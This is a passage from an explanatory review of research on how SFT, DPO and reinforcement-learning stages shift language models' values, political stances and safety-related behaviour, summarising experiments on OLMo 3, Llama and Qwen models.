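*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) measured the stances models took on 550 questions across 11 topics. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each response supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys and counted how often a model picked the majority answer of one group, such as Democrats, rather than that of another.

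All three measures summarize answers, which can form a pattern for shallow reasons. When Liu and colleagues listed the options in reverse order, their trained models' apparent preferences mostly reversed too. The models had probably learned, in part, to favor certain option numbers, since a real commitment to a political position would survive reordering.

### Safety-related values in OLMo 3

Safety-related values, such as attention to a user's age or past trauma, rose during SFT and fell during DPO. The ranking of values changed most during Instruct SFT and DPO, less during Think SFT and least during reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning stage included general chat, which casts doubt on Sun and colleagues' suggestion that this stage changed little because all its rewards were verifiable.

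Much of the movement may be a single change counted many times. For some values, the top-scoring example responses are consistently refusals. For instance, declining a request can count as respect for intellectual property. A model that refuses less often will therefore seem to lose several values at once, and Sun and colleagues conclude that this explains most of the change at DPO. When they built a second test from requests and example responses without refusals, the same values still tended to move together, though less closely.

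### Predicting the change from the preference data

Sun and colleagues tried to predict the effect of DPO before any training, using only the preference data and the SFT checkpoint:

1. For each value v, compute a direction d_v in the model's activations from the test's example responses.
2. For each preference pair, subtract the activation on the rejected response from the activation on the chosen one.
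3. Take the dot product of this difference with d_v. A positive result means that the chosen response lies further along the value's direction.
4. Average over all N pairs and rank the values by their averages.

With h for the activation, the predicted change is

$$\hat\Delta_v=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big\langle h(x_i,y_{c,i})-h(x_i,y_{r,i}),\,d_v\big\rangle$$

Only the ranking matters, because every direction may share a component that almost any dataset would increase. The Spearman correlation between the predicted and actual rankings was 0.741, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The predicted ranks account for about 55 percent of the variance in the actual ones.

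The prediction uses nothing from after training, so the pairs must already contain information about how the values will change. That makes the data a strong candidate for the cause. But the 265 values move together, so they aren't independent tests. A method that detected only that chosen responses refuse less often would rank many values correctly, and Sun and colleagues think their method probably works this way.

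Sun and colleagues got more direct evidence by retraining. They ran DPO on a smaller version of the preference data, once with the original labels and once with the labels reversed. The reversed labels raised the values associated with refusal, and the changes were larger and more predictable than with the original labels. The SFT checkpoint therefore became safer more easily than it became less safe.

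The method failed on HH-Harmless, a set of human comparisons meant to teach harmlessness. The trained model became less safe, even though the chosen responses are safer than the rejected ones. Sun and colleagues point out that even the chosen responses were much less safe than what the SFT model would have written. DPO can apparently pull a model toward the level of the chosen responses as well as in the direction that separates them from the rejected ones. Bharadwaj and Kirk explain the fall in remarks about testing in a similar way, and this result makes their explanation more plausible than the formula for DPO's best fit suggested.

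In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) made a related prediction with a different base model, Llama 3.1 8B, which they trained on OLMo 3's SFT data and then on its preference data. They described the preference pairs using a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into features that often match recognizable concepts. Features more common in chosen than in rejected responses tended to become more common after DPO, with an R² of 0.9. For predictions tied to a particular kind of prompt, R² was 0.58. The test prompts came from the same dataset as the training data, which probably made prediction easier. Safety fell after DPO here too, so the fall does not depend on OLMo 3's pretraining.

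Searching the data for examples would miss some effects. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) reports that when OLMo 3 7B had to choose a sauce, it picked pesto 27 percent of the time after SFT and 67 percent after DPO. Its brand choices also shifted. Yet when the researchers searched 260,000 preference pairs for requests for product advice, they found the favored brand in only three chosen answers and one rejected answer.

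### One mixture, five training paths

Liu and colleagues designed their data to vary one thing at a time. They compared two groups at a time by political party, education or religion, and kept only questions on which the groups' majority answers fell on opposite sides of the scale. They trained on half of the questions, each in 25 rewordings, and used the other half to test generalization. They varied the mixture proportion p, the share of the training signal that favors the first group, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

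The three training methods use p in different ways. Under SFT, the model imitates the first group's answer in a fraction p of the examples. Under DPO, every pair contains both groups' answers, and the first group's is the chosen one in a fraction p of pairs. The third method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes eight answers to each prompt, and those that match a target answer earn a reward. The target is the first group's answer with probability p. Each answer then gets an advantage,

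$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}$$

where r_i is its reward. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If all eight earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that prompt.

The agreement score compares n₁, the number of questions on which the model gives the first group's majority answer, with n₂, the number for the second group:

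$$\text{Agr}(p)=\frac{n_1}{n_1+n_2}$$

A score of 0.5 means equal agreement. The model amplifies the mixture if its score is on the same side of 0.5 as p but further away. For example, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.72 after SFT on 60 percent Democratic answers, an amplification of 12 points.

Liu and colleagues trained the base models of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B. Every training path began with SFT, because the base models almost always picked the first option. All stages before the last used a balanced mixture. The amplification figures below are averages of the published scores over the three models and three group comparisons, and the highest possible value is 25 points. Confidence is 0 when a model spreads its probability evenly over the options and 1 when it puts all of it on one.

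| Path | Amplification, trained questions | Amplification, new questions | Confidence after balanced data | Starting preferences that no final mixture could balance (of 33) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 15.4 | −5.0 | Below 0.25 | 0 (after a second SFT) |
| SFT → DPO | 16.5 | −6.6 | About 0.7 | At most 6 |
| SFT → GRPO | 8.9 | −7.7 | About 0.5 | At most 6 |
| SFT → DPO → GRPO | 4.4 | −10.3 | Over 0.9 | 17 |
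| SFT → GRPO → DPO | 12.9 | −8.8 | Nearly 0.8 | 10 |

The learned preferences carried over to new questions, but more weakly than the mixture itself.

Some of the amplification comes from the score. Suppose an SFT model learns a 60:40 mixture perfectly, giving the Democratic answer a probability of 0.6 on every question. That answer is then always the most likely one, so the agreement score is 1. Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis with full answer distributions and still found amplification, but it was smaller, and it dropped most for SFT. However, this second score compares the model with the groups' actual survey answers, which are often close together. If 55 percent of Democrats and 45 percent of Republicans choose one of two options, a model that gives that option a probability of 0.6 again scores 1. So neither score can show that SFT exaggerates the mixture in the model's probabilities.

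The confidence figures are easier to interpret. SFT on balanced data left the models unsure, while every training path that included DPO made them much more certain. This fits the earlier argument that a model trained with the imitation loss settles at the proportions in its data, while DPO has no such balance point.

Liu and colleagues infer from the last two rows that the order of DPO and GRPO matters. But only the final stage used an unequal mixture, so these paths also differ in which method was applied to that mixture. The two paths that end in GRPO avoid this problem. Comparing them, adding DPO before GRPO lowered amplification in all six comparisons for Llama and OLMo and raised it in all three for Qwen. The effect of a stage can therefore depend on both the stage before it and the base model.

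The proposed explanation for the low figure is that DPO makes a model so confident that its eight answers mostly agree, which leaves GRPO little to learn from. The runs on party questions are consistent with this. After DPO, GRPO needed 80 percent Democratic answers to bring Llama's agreement to 0.74, while SFT reached about the same agreement with 60 percent.

### Changing an existing preference

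In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues continued training from 11 SFT checkpoints per model, each with a different preference on party questions. This experiment compares the two objectives more directly because SFT and DPO started from the same weights and used the same questions. A second round of SFT brought every checkpoint to equal agreement at a mixture between 40 and 60 percent. DPO on balanced data left the checkpoints near their starting preferences.

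The formula for DPO's best fit predicts this result. It multiplies a side's starting odds by (p/(1 − p))^(1/β), where p is the share of pairs that favor that side, so an even split leaves the odds unchanged. With the β of 0.1 that Liu and colleagues used, canceling a preference of 1,000 to 1 requires p/(1 − p) to be 1,000^0.1, or about 2, so about 67 percent of the pairs must favor the other side. The Llama checkpoint trained only on Republican answers became neutral at 70 percent Democratic pairs.

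A reversed preference can also be easy to undo. Liu and colleagues took Llama models trained in two stages and halved the weight change from the second stage. Models that had moved from Republican to Democratic answers switched to Republican answers on 59 percent of the questions where they had agreed with Democrats, compared with 1 percent for models that had favored Democrats throughout.

This design removes several confounds found in released checkpoints by keeping the questions, the groups' answers and the number of examples the same across methods. Three seeds on the party questions gave the same overall pattern. But the SFT learning rate was 40 times that of DPO and GRPO, which could explain some of SFT's ability to overwrite a preference, and the three methods still learned from different responses.

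### SFT against preference tuning with real datasets

Bhatia and colleagues also trained their own models but mostly used existing datasets. They fine-tuned the same Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models on either WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, or Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions. On immigration, WildChat raised the neutral share of Llama 3 3B's stances by 38 points, nearly all within the first tenth of training. Alpaca left neutrality almost unchanged and raised support by 15 points. These shifts matched the leanings of the data, as 72 percent of the relevant WildChat responses were neutral and 67 percent of Alpaca's were supportive. Because the base model and loss were held fixed, this is good evidence that SFT data shape a model's stances.

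Bhatia and colleagues then applied PPO, DPO and SimPO with two standard preference datasets. They concluded that preference tuning rarely changes the values that SFT establishes, but their figures are less clear-cut. After training on UltraFeedback, the neutral share fell by 5 to 24 points for all three methods on all three topics. SimPO raised support on climate change by 27 points, more than Alpaca had raised it on immigration.

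They attribute the mostly small effects to the data, because the chosen and rejected responses usually take similar stances. To test this, they generated one supportive and one opposing response to each of 9,453 prompts. When the supportive response was the chosen one, support on immigration rose by 53 points under DPO, 15 under SimPO and none under PPO. The effect therefore depends on the training objective even when the pairs are identical. This ranking of methods may not hold for other behaviors, since SimPO raised capitulation more than DPO did on OLMo 3's pairs.

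How much the paired responses differ may explain much of the variation in the three studies' results. In standard preference datasets, the two responses rarely differ in the values they express, so DPO gets little training signal about values. OLMo 3's developers deliberately paired strong responses with weak ones, and these apparently also differed in willingness to comply. Liu and colleagues put opposing answers in every pair, and DPO then shifted preferences about as far as SFT did.

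Even so, no objective consistently changes values more than the others. *Value Alignment Tax* (2026) trained models toward particular values under matched conditions. SFT produced the larger average gain for stimulation (0.253, against 0.081 for DPO), but for power, DPO produced a gain of 0.093 and SFT a loss of 0.011.

### The price of control

Liu and colleagues can identify causes that released checkpoints leave uncertain, but only for a training recipe much simpler than those used to build the models people use. Their party corpus had 2,500 examples whose answers were single survey options, while OLMo 3's DPO stage used about 260,000 pairs of full responses. Amplification persisted under SFT when they mixed in five general-knowledge questions for every opinion example. It also persisted on the other training paths at a ratio of one to one, and when training started from instruct models.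 But letting the models reason before they answered mostly removed the amplification, so changing the response format can alter the main result.

Released models also learn from text that other models wrote, which the main experiments leave out. Liu and colleagues tested this separately by training small models on opinionated teacher models' answers to mathematics, knowledge and commonsense questions. Students of opposing teachers differed in agreement by 1.5 to 5.6 points on average, compared with 63 points for the teachers. Data with no visible opinions can therefore still pass some on, though the effect is small.

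Researchers can make controlled data more realistic by selecting it from existing datasets. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) does this for 66 values, using a judge model to find relevant pairs in six preference datasets. A similar selection could test Sun and colleagues' account of OLMo 3. Researchers would balance the preference data so that refusals were equally common among chosen and rejected responses, then rerun DPO from the released SFT checkpoint with several seeds. If safety-related values still fell, a difference in refusal rates between chosen and rejected responses could not be the whole cause.
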